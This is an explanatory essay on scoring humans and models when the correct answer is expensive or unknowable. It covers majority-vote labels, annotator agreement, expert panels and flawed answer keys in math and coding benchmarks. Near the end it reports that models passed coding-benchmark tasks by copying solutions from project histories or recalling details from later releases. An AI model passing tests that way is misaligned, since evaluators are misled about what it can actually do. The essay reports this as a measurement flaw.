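# Evaluating humans and models against an oracle that is expensive or impossible to query

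## What an oracle is and how scores against human labels mislead

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, such as emails into spam and not spam. Researchers measure a classifier's accuracy by running it on test items and counting how often it gives the right category. For most tasks, they pay annotators to label each item and then treat those labels as the truth. This works well enough while the annotators are much better than the model. Once the model makes fewer mistakes than the annotators, some of the errors counted against it are errors in the labels.

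The alternative is to measure against an oracle, meaning a source that gives the correct answer to every item of a task, whether or not anyone can consult it. For a few tasks, the oracle is easy to consult. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2023) wrote a program that draws images of 20 to 40 coloured shapes, and asked people to name the most common colour in each. The program's records show that one image has 15 blue objects, 14 red and 11 yellow, so the correct answer is blue. This is the image's oracle label, meaning the oracle's answer to that one item.

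Ten workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, labelled 100 of these images and were right 83.6% of the time on average. That figure is their oracle accuracy, the share of items on which a person or model gives the oracle's answer. When the task was to identify the most common of five shapes, average accuracy fell to 54.2%, even though the workers were experienced and the task had an objective answer.

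Without the program's records, an evaluator would have to use the workers' answers. A reference label is the answer that an evaluation scores against, and it may be wrong. It is often an aggregated label, which combines several annotators' labels into one, usually by majority vote. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, a widely used test of whether one sentence follows from another, uses the majority label from five annotators. Scoring a model against such labels measures agreement, the share of items on which two sources give the same answer, right or wrong. Xu and colleagues point out that on many benchmarks (standard test sets with reference labels), agreement is confused with oracle accuracy.

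How far the two diverge depends partly on whether people make the same mistakes. Two sources have independent errors if, once the correct answer is known, one source's mistake doesn't help predict the other's. Their errors are correlated if both are wrong on the same items more often than they would be if the errors were independent. Some correlation is normal, because a hard image is hard for everyone. In the colour task, annotators were right 83.6% of the time overall and 85.0% of the time when a colleague had got the same image right, so their errors were close to independent. In the shape task, the figures were 54.2% and 58.6%.

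### A better model with a worse score

Suppose the colour task is a yes-or-no question about whether blue is the most common colour. Three annotators answer every item. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The evaluator has no access to the program's records and uses the majority answer as the reference label.

The majority is right when all three are right (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384), for a total of 0.896. Voting therefore raises accuracy from 80% for a single label to 89.6% for the reference labels, but about one reference label in ten is still wrong.

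To get a human score to compare with the model's, the evaluator scores one of the three annotators against the majority. His own vote is part of that majority, so he disagrees with it only when both of the others vote against him. That happens when he is right and both are wrong (0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032), or when he is wrong and both are right (0.2 × 0.64 = 0.128). He therefore disagrees with the majority on 16% of items and scores 84%, four points above his true accuracy.

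The model has an oracle accuracy of 85%, and its errors are independent of the annotators'. It agrees with the majority when both are right (0.85 × 0.896 = 0.7616) or both are wrong (0.15 × 0.104 = 0.0156), which adds up to 0.7772. The evaluator therefore reports 84% for the human and 77.7% for the model, and concludes that the model falls short of the human, although it makes a quarter fewer mistakes.

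Out of 1,000 items, the model answers 850 correctly. The majority is wrong on about 88 of those, so the model loses credit for them. On about 16 other items, the model makes the same mistake as the majority and gets credit for it, which brings its score to about 777. The annotator loses credit on only 32 correct answers, because his own vote counts toward the majority and so the majority is seldom wrong when he is right. He also gains credit for 72 mistakes that at least one colleague shared.

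An obvious fix is to score a human whose vote does not count toward the majority label. A fourth annotator, also 80% accurate and independent of the rest, agrees with the majority on 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 73.8% of items. The model now scores higher than the human, as it should. But both scores understate true accuracy, by about six points for the human and seven for the model, so the gap between them shrinks from five points to four.

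| Source | Oracle accuracy | Score against the majority |
|---|---|---|
| One of the three annotators | 80% | 84.0% |
| A fourth annotator | 80% | 73.8% |
| The model | 85% | 77.7% |
| The oracle | 100% | 89.6% |
| A copy of the majority | 89.6% | 100% |

The last two rows show the most serious problem. A perfect source scores 89.6%, because it is marked wrong whenever the majority is wrong. A model that reproduced every majority answer, mistakes included, would score 100%. Above a certain level, a rising score may therefore mean that a model is learning the annotators' mistakes, and the score alone is not enough to distinguish this from real improvement.

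For any yes/no task with independent errors, the general rule is short. If a source has oracle accuracy q and the reference labels have oracle accuracy r, the expected score is

score = q × r + (1 − q) × (1 − r) = (1 − r) + q × (2r − 1).

With r = 0.896, the score is 0.104 + 0.792q. The score rises with q as long as r is above one half, so the comparison with the fourth annotator ranks the two correctly. To match the 84% of the annotator who helped write the reference labels, a model would need a true accuracy of about 92.9%.

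Inverting the formula to q = (score − 0.104) / 0.792 turns the model's 77.7% back into 85%. This requires knowing r, which is itself an accuracy against the oracle. It also requires independent errors, and a model trained on labels from the same annotators may well have learned to make their mistakes. Correlated errors among the annotators also distort the scores. If all three always erred together, voting would not improve on their individual accuracy of 80%, each annotator would score 100% against the majority, and the independent 85% model would score 71%.

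Here, a model is superhuman if it has higher oracle accuracy than a stated human reference, so the result depends on which humans it is compared with. The 85% model is superhuman compared with any one of these annotators, but not compared with the three of them voting together, who reach 89.6%.

### The supposed ceiling

Many researchers go further and treat agreement between annotators as an upper limit on how well a model can perform. They reason that if two people agree on only 68% of items, a model shouldn't be expected to score above 68%.

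The three annotators are a counterexample to this. Two of them agree when both are right (0.64) or both are wrong (0.04), which is 68% of the time. The 85% model agrees with each annotator on 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 71% of items, which is above the supposed ceiling. The oracle would agree with each annotator 80% of the time. Under these assumptions, a model exceeds the ceiling as soon as it is more accurate than the annotators.

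Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, searched the literature on language processing for the source of the idea that agreement between annotators limits machine performance, and paid a professional search service to do the same. Neither search found a source that establishes the limit, and papers that asserted it cited nothing for it. Boguslav and Cohen quote six explicit statements of the claim, some by leading researchers, with important differences in wording. Ormandjieva, Hussain and Kosseim call average agreement an upper bound on the accuracy of any classifier, which is false in the example above. Resnik and Lin wrote that agreement "defines the upper limit on our ability to measure automated performance". This claim about measurement has some merit, because with noisy reference labels a perfect model scores 89.6% and real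 differences between models look smaller, but it does not imply that the models themselves can get no better.

Boguslav and Cohen then looked for counterexamples. From about 100 candidate papers they kept six, which reported 20 systems that scored higher than the annotators' agreement. The tasks included finding medical terms in clinical notes, detecting heart attacks from patient records, spotting deception in courtroom testimony, and catching stress errors in the German of French speakers. Median agreement between annotators was 0.75, and the systems' median performance was 0.836. In one shared task on clinical timelines, a few systems even beat the agreement between the annotators and the adjudicator who settled the final reference labels, which is a harder standard than agreement between two ordinary annotators.

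As proof that the limit can be broken, this is good evidence, with one weakness. Most of the papers measured the systems by F1 (the harmonic mean of precision, the share of a system's positive answers that are correct, and recall, the share of true positives that it finds). Annotator agreement more often comes as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

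Boguslav and Cohen justify the comparison by arguing that chance agreement is practically zero in tasks such as marking the boundaries of a phrase, where kappa and F1 coincide. In a yes/no task, chance agreement is far from zero. The three annotators agree on 68% of items, and if half of the correct answers are yes, their kappa is (0.68 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.36. Someone flipping a coin would have an F1 of about 0.5 and would appear to beat them. The comparison may have favored some of the 20 systems in the same way, though the deception detectors outscored the raw agreement as well as the kappa.

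Boguslav and Cohen also argue that their cases are more than noise, because performance and agreement correlate strongly among the 20 systems (0.807). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they selected systems that scored above the agreement, and this selection creates a correlation by itself. If we take pairs of unrelated random numbers and keep only those in which the second is larger, the two numbers will correlate at about 0.5.

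Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided mismatched measures by simulating the whole process and using the same measure for model-annotator and annotator-annotator agreement. They interpreted the ceiling claim as saying that a model's agreement with an annotator cannot exceed the agreement between two annotators. In their first experiment, each item was a single number x drawn from a normal distribution. Two simulated annotators independently labeled items 1 with probability 1 / (1 + e^−x) and 0 otherwise. Both labeled the same 100 test items, and each labeled half of a 1,000-item training set. Richie and colleagues trained a logistic regression (a standard statistical classifier) on the combined training labels, and ran the experiment 100 times. On average, the model's F1 against the annotators was 0.67, and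 the annotators' F1 against each other was 0.58. The corresponding kappas were about 0.35 and 0.16.

If two annotators each have a 70% chance of answering yes to an item, independently of each other, they agree with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A model that always gives the likelier answer agrees with each of them 70% of the time. The model's agreement is higher because its answer doesn't vary, so only one annotator's noise lowers it instead of two. The two simulated annotators follow the same rule, so they could also be one person labelling the test items twice, which means a person's consistency with themselves isn't an upper limit on a model's score either.

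The first set-up favours the model, so Richie and colleagues ran a second experiment that favoured it less. They let one annotator lean towards yes and the other towards no, and made both more consistent to raise kappa to levels that practitioners would accept. They also hid from the model a second variable that the annotators used, and made the model's answers noisy in half of the runs. The model beat the annotators' agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations. Seven of the eight losses came with a noisy model. In the eighth, the model answered consistently but lacked an important variable, while the annotators were consistent and followed the same rule. In the combination Richie and colleagues consider realistic (kappa of 0.61, annotators who differ a little, a model that misses a minor variable), the model beat the annotators' agreement.

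The 46 out of 54 does not estimate how often models win in practice, because the range for the hidden variable was chosen to make both results occur. The experiment does show that a model will usually exceed the annotators' agreement with each other if it has good access to the information they use, and will fall short if its access is poor. Differences between the annotators helped the model, because a model trained on one strict and one lenient annotator settles between them and is then closer to each than they are to each other.

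This also explains why the ceiling looked real for so long. Most older models lacked much of what annotators draw on, so they scored below the agreement between annotators. Agreement also predicts model performance, with a correlation of 0.48 across the runs of the first experiment. When an annotator happened to give the likelier answer on more test items, his labels matched more of the model's, which are always the likelier answer, and more of the other annotator's, which usually are. Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016), in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, took the ceiling as their main hypothesis. Their classifiers came close to the annotators' agreement on three data sets and fell short of it on three others. A ceiling would produce this pattern, but so would classifiers that were not very good yet. A weaker claim still holds, which *SemClinBr*, a paper on a collection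 of Portuguese clinical notes, quotes from Roberts and colleagues: agreement between annotators is "an indication of how hard a recognition task is".

Richie and colleagues give an example of this mistake. In 2015, Hill, Reichart and Korhonen took the ceiling for granted, judged that programs had reached it on the existing tests of word similarity, and collected a new set of human ratings. The older sets might have remained useful for longer. The mistake also gives a team a reason to stop improving a model that it believes has reached the limit.

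However, a model that exceeds the agreement between annotators is not necessarily right. Richie and colleagues had no oracle in their simulations and measured only agreement. If annotators share a misconception, a model that shares it can agree with them very well.

### Models that outpredict their own teachers

Psychologists met this problem decades before machine learning benchmarks existed. In a 1954 book, Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting how people will behave or how patients will fare: clinical prediction, in which an expert studies and judges the case, and statistical prediction, in which a formula combines the recorded facts. Meehl counted 16 to 20 studies, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the experts or better (quoted in Pollock, *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*). *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove and colleagues,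 2000) later pooled a much larger set of studies and put the average advantage of formulas at about 10%. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In much of the rest, they performed similarly.

Those comparisons can seem unfair to the experts, since whoever builds a formula may fit it to known outcomes. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tested formulas that were fitted without known outcomes. He used data that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists, who had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic using their scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula that predicted the psychologist's ratings from the 11 scores, without using the patients' diagnoses. He then compared both the ratings and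 the formula's predictions with the diagnoses. For 86% of the psychologists, the formula did better than the psychologist. When he fitted the formulas on a tenth of the cases and tested them on the others, they still did better in 72% of the comparisons.

Goldberg's explanation is that a person's judgments contain a rule plus random error from tiredness, boredom and distraction, and the formula keeps the rule and drops the error. An equation that Tucker had published in 1964 lets him weigh what the formula gains against what it loses. If validity is the correlation between ratings and diagnoses, then

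validity of the psychologist = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)
validity of the formula = G × Re.

Here Re is how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnoses, Rs is how well a linear formula predicts the psychologist, G is the correlation between those two formulas' predictions, and C is the accuracy of the part of the psychologist's judgment that no linear formula captures. The averages were G = 0.68, Re = 0.46, Rs = 0.77 and C = 0.08. The validity of the formula that predicts the psychologist is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The psychologist's own validity is roughly 0.24 from the linear part plus 0.05 from the rest, close to the average of 0.28 that Goldberg reports. The psychologists had some insight that the formulas missed, but it added less to their accuracy than their inconsistency took away.

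The gain is small, and averaging the psychologists' ratings helped more. The mean rating of all 29 had a validity of 0.35, better than the typical formula. A formula fitted to that mean did slightly worse (0.33), presumably because averaging had already removed most of the random error. The majority vote of the three annotators reaches 89.6% for the same reason. Neither averaging nor fitting a formula removes an error that all the judges share. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's point that a formula built from judges with a common misconception will reproduce it. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, Dawes found that other formulas whose weights were not fitted to outcomes, including formulas with equal weights, also beat clinical intuition at predicting numerical outcomes.

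Goldberg's study scored psychologists and formulas against the diagnosis each patient had received, which is a reference label in the terms used here. He included only patients with a clear diagnosis, which helps, but a systematic error in the diagnoses would still have affected the scores of both psychologists and formulas.

### What "more objective" means

Xu and colleagues describe evaluation against a genuine oracle as "more objective and reliable" than evaluation against human labels. "Objective" here means only that the score no longer depends on who labelled the data.

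The 85% model shows how large that dependence can be. Against the majority vote of three annotators who are each 80% accurate, it scores 77.7%. With three annotators at 70%, the majority would be right on 78.4% of items and the model would score 69.9%. With three at 90%, the majority would be right on 97.2% and the model would score 83.0%. The choice of annotators alone moves the same model's score on the same images by 13 points. Measured against the oracle, the model scores 85% in all three cases. With oracle scores, two laboratories that hired different annotators could compare their results directly, and either could compare a human with a model without asking whose votes went into the reference.

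The score still depends on other human choices. People picked the test items, and a set with more close counts would lower everyone's accuracy. They also chose the question. The size of the objects does not matter in the colour task, but if the question had been which colour covers the most area, some of the oracle labels would be different. Accuracy against an oracle is meaningful even when the oracle is unavailable. The 85% model would be right on 85% of the images even if the program had deleted its records, and Xu and colleagues derive bounds on accuracy for cases where nobody can check the oracle's labels. But a correct answer must exist, and for some tasks, such as saying which part of a picture is most striking, there may be no agreed answer.

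## Choosing the correct answer to measure against, and a substitute for it

An evaluator has to decide what makes an answer correct before asking who should supply the correct answers. Suppose the task is to say whether a chest X-ray is abnormal. "Abnormal" could mean that something is wrong in the patient's chest, which a CT scan (a far more detailed, three-dimensional X-ray) would usually show, or that a trained reader can see something wrong in the image itself. A small nodule behind a rib makes the chest abnormal, but the image may look normal.

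In *Performance of a deep-learning algorithm for referable thoracic abnormalities on chest radiographs* (2021), Kim, Kim and colleagues measured how much the choice of correct answer matters. They ran a commercial program on the X-rays of 5,887 people who had also had a chest CT within a month, as part of a health check. Three radiologists, relying mainly on the CT scans, found abnormalities that needed follow-up in 618 people. Three other radiologists then looked for abnormalities on the X-rays of those 618. At least one of them saw something in 405 cases, and only 227 were clear enough for several of them to report.

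The program's score changed with the answer it was measured against, even though its outputs stayed the same. Kim and colleagues used the AUC, which is the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen abnormal case a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. The AUC was 0.77 against the CT findings, 0.84 against the 405 visible cases and 0.87 against the 227 clear ones. It rose from 0.74 to 0.91 at one hospital but only from 0.71 to 0.75 at another, which had more abnormalities of kinds the program was not built to find.

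Both standards are legitimate. A screening service that wants to know how many sick people it will miss needs the CT figure. A hospital deciding whether the program can replace a radiologist who sees the same image has more use for the figures based on radiologists' readings. Those figures are flawed, however, because the radiologists re-read only the X-rays of people with abnormal CT scans, so their readings could remove cases from the abnormal group but not add any.

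### How much the oracle will answer

Once the evaluator has decided which fact to measure against, they can ask who or what could establish it, and how much time and money that would take. The answers differ greatly between tasks.

| Access to the oracle | Example | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | Who wins a chess endgame | Tables of perfect play, complete for up to seven pieces |
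| Costly | Whether a tumour is malignant | A biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a tissue sample |
| Late | Which party will win next year's election | The result, once it is in |
| For some cases only | Whether a defendant would return to court if released on bail | The defendant's conduct, which nobody sees if the judge refuses bail |
| Absent or contested | Whether a comment is toxic, or a wine good | None that everyone accepts |

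Formal proof checkers also belong in the first row. These programs verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, such as Lean. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes links to Lean proofs for some of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems that models have solved. A checker leaves almost no doubt that the proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what Erdős meant.

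Even expensive oracles, such as biopsies and laboratory assays, usually rely on a person's judgment to interpret the result. In *Assessment of deep learning assistance for the pathological diagnosis of gastric cancer*, three senior pathologists independently examined 110 tissue slides. Where they disagreed, they reviewed the slides together at a microscope with several eyepieces until they agreed. A biopsy still brings the evaluator much closer to the truth than a scan does.

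The same task can also belong in different rows, depending on how the cases were collected. Everyone in the chest X-ray study had a CT scan, so the better measurement was available for every case. Kim and colleagues note that in ordinary practice, doctors order a CT when an X-ray looks suspicious or unclear. An evaluator who collected routine hospital records would therefore have CT findings for only some cases, and most of the cases without them would be X-rays that looked normal.

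### Which humans

The choice of human reference can change whether a model counts as superhuman. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Eight teams, made up of about forty strong undergraduates and specialists, had 4.5 hours to solve 23 problems. They could use the internet but not generative AI. OpenAI's o4-mini, then the best model on the benchmark, solved five of the problems, or 22%. That was more than the average team's 19% but less than the 35% solved by at least one team.

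The model beat the average team but lost to all the teams combined. Neither comparison is quite fair. None of the eight teams had specialists in all four of the advanced fields on the test, which lowered the average. The combined score gives humans eight attempts at each problem and the model only one, and it assumes that someone could pick out the right answer from eight different ones. Epoch AI estimates that a reasonable human score on these problems would be 20% to 30%. The gap between the model and the average team is also less than one problem, which is too small to support a strong conclusion.

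Time spent also affects the comparison. The model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while participants who answered a survey spent about 40 minutes on their favourite one. More hours would probably have helped the humans more than the model. An evaluator should give people the time they need when measuring what they can do, but limit both people and the model to an hour when measuring what an hour of work produces.

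Individual experts vary as well. *Deep Learning for Accurate Diagnosis of Liver Tumor* compared models and radiologists with pathology or formal reports. One model matched the reports in 79.1% of cases, one radiologist in 88.1% and another in 77.1%. The term "expert-level" would cover both comparisons, although the model did slightly better than one radiologist and clearly worse than the other.

A model should be compared with whoever would otherwise do the work. In a clinic with one general ophthalmologist, that means comparing it with her rather than with a panel of professors. If a panel normally makes the decision, beating its average member proves little. The people in the comparison should see the same information as the model, and they should not be the people who wrote the answer key, because their own votes would raise their scores. In the gastric cancer study, the 16 pathologists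 tested had no part in setting the reference diagnoses.

### When people disagree about the answer

There are two views of why annotators disagree about toxicity or taste. The first is that there is a right answer, which annotators sometimes miss because they are tired, careless or confused about the instructions. The remedy is to collect more labels and combine them. The second is that annotators sincerely hold different opinions, so a majority label hides the views of a minority who are not mistaken.

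Each view is right about some tasks. When eye doctors miss a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, the bulge still exists. When one forum moderator would delete a post and another would keep it, it's harder to say what fact they are missing. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which moderators of the same forum disagreed on 29% of removed posts. Clearer instructions don't always help. In another study the paper cites, giving annotators a definition of hate speech did little to improve their agreement.

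Some papers reject the view that disagreement is noise but still assume it in their mathematics. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) argues that disagreement is "not noise to suppress, but signal to model". It shows that majority votes can make rankings of AI systems unstable, since removing one annotator can flip any item decided by a single vote. But its model assumes that every item has one true level of correctness, which annotators report with varying reliability. Under that assumption, disagreement is evidence about the annotators, and a sincere difference of opinion would be counted as an annotator's bias.

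Gordon and colleagues found a practical way to separate part of the noise from the rest, which is to ask the same person twice. They define a person's primary label as the one he would give most often if he could label the same item again and again without remembering his earlier answers. Let p be the probability that any single answer differs from it. On a yes/no question, he contradicts himself when exactly one of his two answers is off, which happens with probability

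r = 2 × p × (1 − p), so that p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.

The evaluator can observe r and work out p. If a share s of the annotators say yes, the estimated share whose primary label is yes is

(s − p) / (1 − 2p),

with results below zero set to zero. Gordon and colleagues used this on a collection of 1.8 million online comments that annotators had rated for toxicity, including about 100,000 repeated ratings. Among comments with 55% to 60% of votes on one side, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives p = 0.176. A comment that six of ten annotators called toxic therefore has an estimated split of about 65% to 35%. The correction makes the majority larger, but a substantial minority remains.

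They then scored an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority answer, so it is perfect when measured against majority labels. Its AUC on toxicity was only 0.73 when measured against the estimated primary labels of individual annotators, and it found only 49% of the toxic labels. A real classifier's AUC fell from 0.97 against majority labels to 0.73 against the estimated primary labels. The imaginary classifier reached 62.6% accuracy on rating the credibility of news articles, and 99.7% on choosing which sense of a word a sentence uses, a task where people rarely disagree for long.

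The method worked moderately well when checked against annotators who had rated the same comment at least three times, so their usual answers were known. It closed 27% of the gap in accuracy and 36% of the gap in AUC between ordinary labels and those usual answers. The estimates also depend on how p is obtained. Where a data set has no repeated ratings, Gordon and colleagues infer p from patterns across annotators, which raises the AUC on toxicity from 0.73 to 0.81.

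Their results for photographs of everyday objects and animals show a larger limitation. The imaginary classifier scored only 91.1% on these, although whether an animal is a cat or a dog is not a matter of opinion. An annotator who consistently mistakes one blurry animal for another has a stable answer that is wrong. Asking twice can show that an answer is stable, but not whether it is an opinion or a misconception. To tell those apart, the evaluator still has to decide whether the question has a correct answer.

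Preferences are the clearest case where there is no fixed correct answer to measure against. In *Imprecise oracles impose limits to predictability in supervised learning*, Sifar and Srivastava asked 58 people to choose between safe and risky payments, such as 20 tokens for certain or a 20% chance of 100. When the same people faced the same choices a week or two later, their answers matched the earlier ones with a median kappa of only 0.25. The model that Sifar and Srivastava tested on these data agreed with people's choices at 0.23. They find it odd that published models had reached 0.43 and 0.51, but those figures come from other data sets, and simulations by Richie and colleagues showed that a model can match a person better than the person matches himself. The experiment does show that people often had no settled preference for a model to predict.

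Where no oracle exists, "accuracy" and "superhuman" are the wrong words. An evaluator can instead report what share of a named population agrees with the model's decisions, what share agrees with a typical person's decisions on the same items, and how often people give the same answer when shown an item again. If groups of users differ, the evaluator should report each group separately. Naming the population matters because, as Gordon and colleagues warn, the annotators may not resemble the people the decisions affect.

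It is also useful to check how far people agree before scoring anything. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, used later astronomy papers to judge whether research questions had proved fruitful. Two people who sorted 90 cases into categories like "answered" and "partially addressed" agreed with a kappa of 0.17, while leading models agreed with one another at 0.60. Someone who looked only at the models would have thought the categories far more reliable than they were. Mao concludes that the categories themselves had failed, and treats the absolute scores as dependent on who rates the cases.

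### Substitutes for a missing oracle

When a correct answer exists but the oracle is unavailable, medical researchers usually use a panel of experts instead. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* notes that reading a chest X-ray is often the only possible way to label it, and that reading errors worsen both the validation and the resulting algorithm. The main choice is whether the experts vote on the answer or discuss it.

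Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning*, had three retina specialists independently grade 1,958 photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The specialists then discussed every photograph they disagreed on until they reached a consensus. Measured against this consensus, the individual specialists had found between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases of moderate or worse disease. Their majority vote had found 88.1%, and the other 11.9% were identified only through discussion.

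The choice of reference also changed what Krause and colleagues learned about their model. When they gave it higher-resolution images, its AUC for detecting mild or worse disease rose only slightly when measured against the specialists' majority vote, but rose from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus. A team with only the majority vote might well have decided that higher resolution wasn't worth the extra computation.

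The graders' errors suggest why. When a separate group of three ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, their majority grade differed from the consensus most often because they had missed a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. A microaneurysm could take up one pixel or less at the old resolution of 299 by 299 pixels, but took up nearly seven at the new one. The sharper images let the model find small lesions that voting experts tend to overlook, and it gets no credit for these when it is scored against the majority label.

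Discussion has its own weaknesses. Some of the specialists' disagreements were about where one grade ends and the next begins, and they settled these by defining the grades more precisely. The consensus on a borderline image is therefore partly a decision, and another panel could have set the boundary elsewhere. The specialists said they graded more precisely than they would in everyday practice. A senior or stubborn member can also sway the others without being right, which is a reason to record independent grades first, as this panel did.

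Discussion also doesn't correct errors that everyone makes. The panel discussed only images on which its members had disagreed. The three annotators from the previous section, each right 80% of the time with independent errors, would disagree on 48% of items. If discussion always led them to the right answer, it would raise the accuracy of their labels from 89.6% to 99.2%. On the remaining 0.8% of items, all three would give the same wrong answer, so nobody would bring those items up. Correlated errors would make that share larger.

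The problem is worse when the model's own output helps determine the reference answer. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* tested a program that looks for blood clots in the lungs on CT scans. If the program and the radiologist's report agreed, the researchers took the shared answer as correct, and doctors reviewed only the scans where they disagreed. This saves a lot of work, but it overstates the accuracy of both the program and the radiologists, because mistakes they share are counted as correct.

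Suppose 100 patients have clots, the radiologist and the program each find 90, and both miss the same 6. Reviewers correctly settle the 8 cases that only one of the two found. The answer key then contains 94 clots, and both appear to have found 90 of 94, or 95.7%, when the true figure is 90%. The reviewers in this study could also see the program's output and the report, which may have swayed them.

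*Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service* took the opposite approach. Two senior radiologists reviewed all 229 CT examinations without seeing the program's output or the first readers' reports. They saw the output only later, for an exploratory analysis of errors. This keeps the answer key independent, but it counts a real lesion as a false alarm if only the program noticed it. The best compromise seems to be to keep the blind score as the main result and report the later corrections separately.

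A more accurate measurement avoids many of these difficulties, since a CT scan can show what a radiologist misses on an X-ray. But it can also change what is being evaluated. Guided by CT scans, the radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study marked very faint abnormalities that would have been hard to find on the X-ray alone. The patients who lack the more accurate measurement may also be the ones who seemed healthy, and a disease can change between the two tests.

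Relabelling an existing test set is cheaper. The evaluator asks more careful people to check the old labels, then corrects the wrong ones and discards items that can't be corrected. Discarding items is the risky step. Gordon and colleagues object to the common practice of dropping items on which annotators disagree, because it removes the hardest cases, which users will still send, and makes every model look better.

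Evaluators can also build tasks whose answers they already know, as Xu and colleagues did with their images of coloured shapes. The labels are as reliable as the program that generates the items. It is less certain how far the results carry over to other tasks. Even in that experiment, workers did far worse on shapes than on colours, so a score on generated images is weak evidence of performance on images of retinas.

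### Errors in expert answer keys

Even tests written by specialists in exact subjects can contain many errors. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, many of which take a researcher hours or days to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The figure rose after people checked the flags, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the update of 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

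Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a secondary account, reports that all scores rose after the correction and the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. One would expect this if most of the errors had lowered every model's score about equally. The errors may affect comparisons with people more. The competition in which o4-mini narrowly beat the average team used problems from before the correction, and one faulty problem among the 23 would be enough to change that result.

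In programming benchmarks, the answer key is usually a set of automated tests. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems taken from real software projects. A model reads the description of a fault and changes the code, and it passes if the changed code passes tests it has not seen. OpenAI selected the 500 problems in 2024 by having three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidates. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of the 138 selected problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

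In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description didn't mention, so a working fix that used a different name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One description covered a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

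The 59.4% applies to the problems that were hard for o3, and the rate in the other 362 could be very different. Even so, the 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the benchmark. A flawless programmer who had never seen the solutions would struggle to score much above 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it as well and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of all public tasks), and software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The other 445 tasks had no such review. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an audit of the whole set that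 found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable, meaning that a model cannot fairly pass them. OpenAI's higher estimate also counts tasks that are too easy to pass.

### Auditing passes as well as failures

Reviewing a model's answers that were marked wrong will find errors in the answer key where the model was right. It will miss errors where the key gave credit for a wrong answer, because those answers were marked correct.

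Such false passes are more common with some kinds of answer than others. If a mathematics problem asks for a large number and the key is wrong, a model is unlikely to give the same wrong number unless it makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key. Nearly all the grading errors are then correct answers marked wrong. On a yes/no question with a wrong key, every wrong answer passes. In software, a test that checks too little passes incomplete work. OpenAI's engineers named this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, while the supervised agents named it for 4.1%.

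The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10% of all tasks were both broken and passed. Weak tests would explain some of these passes, and leaked answers would explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after finding that models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks required a parameter that was not in the description, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software.

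Reviewing only a model's failures can badly inflate its score. Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 items. The evaluator reviews all 100 failures, finds that the model was right in 40 of them, and raises its score from 80% to 88%. Reviewers then check 80 of the 400 passes, chosen at random, and find 8 wrong answers that the key had accepted. That suggests about 40 false passes in all, so the best estimate of the model's accuracy is (400 + 40 − 40) / 500, or 80% again. Because only 80 passes were checked, the number of false passes could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 75. That puts the true accuracy between about 73% and 84%, below the revised score of 88%.

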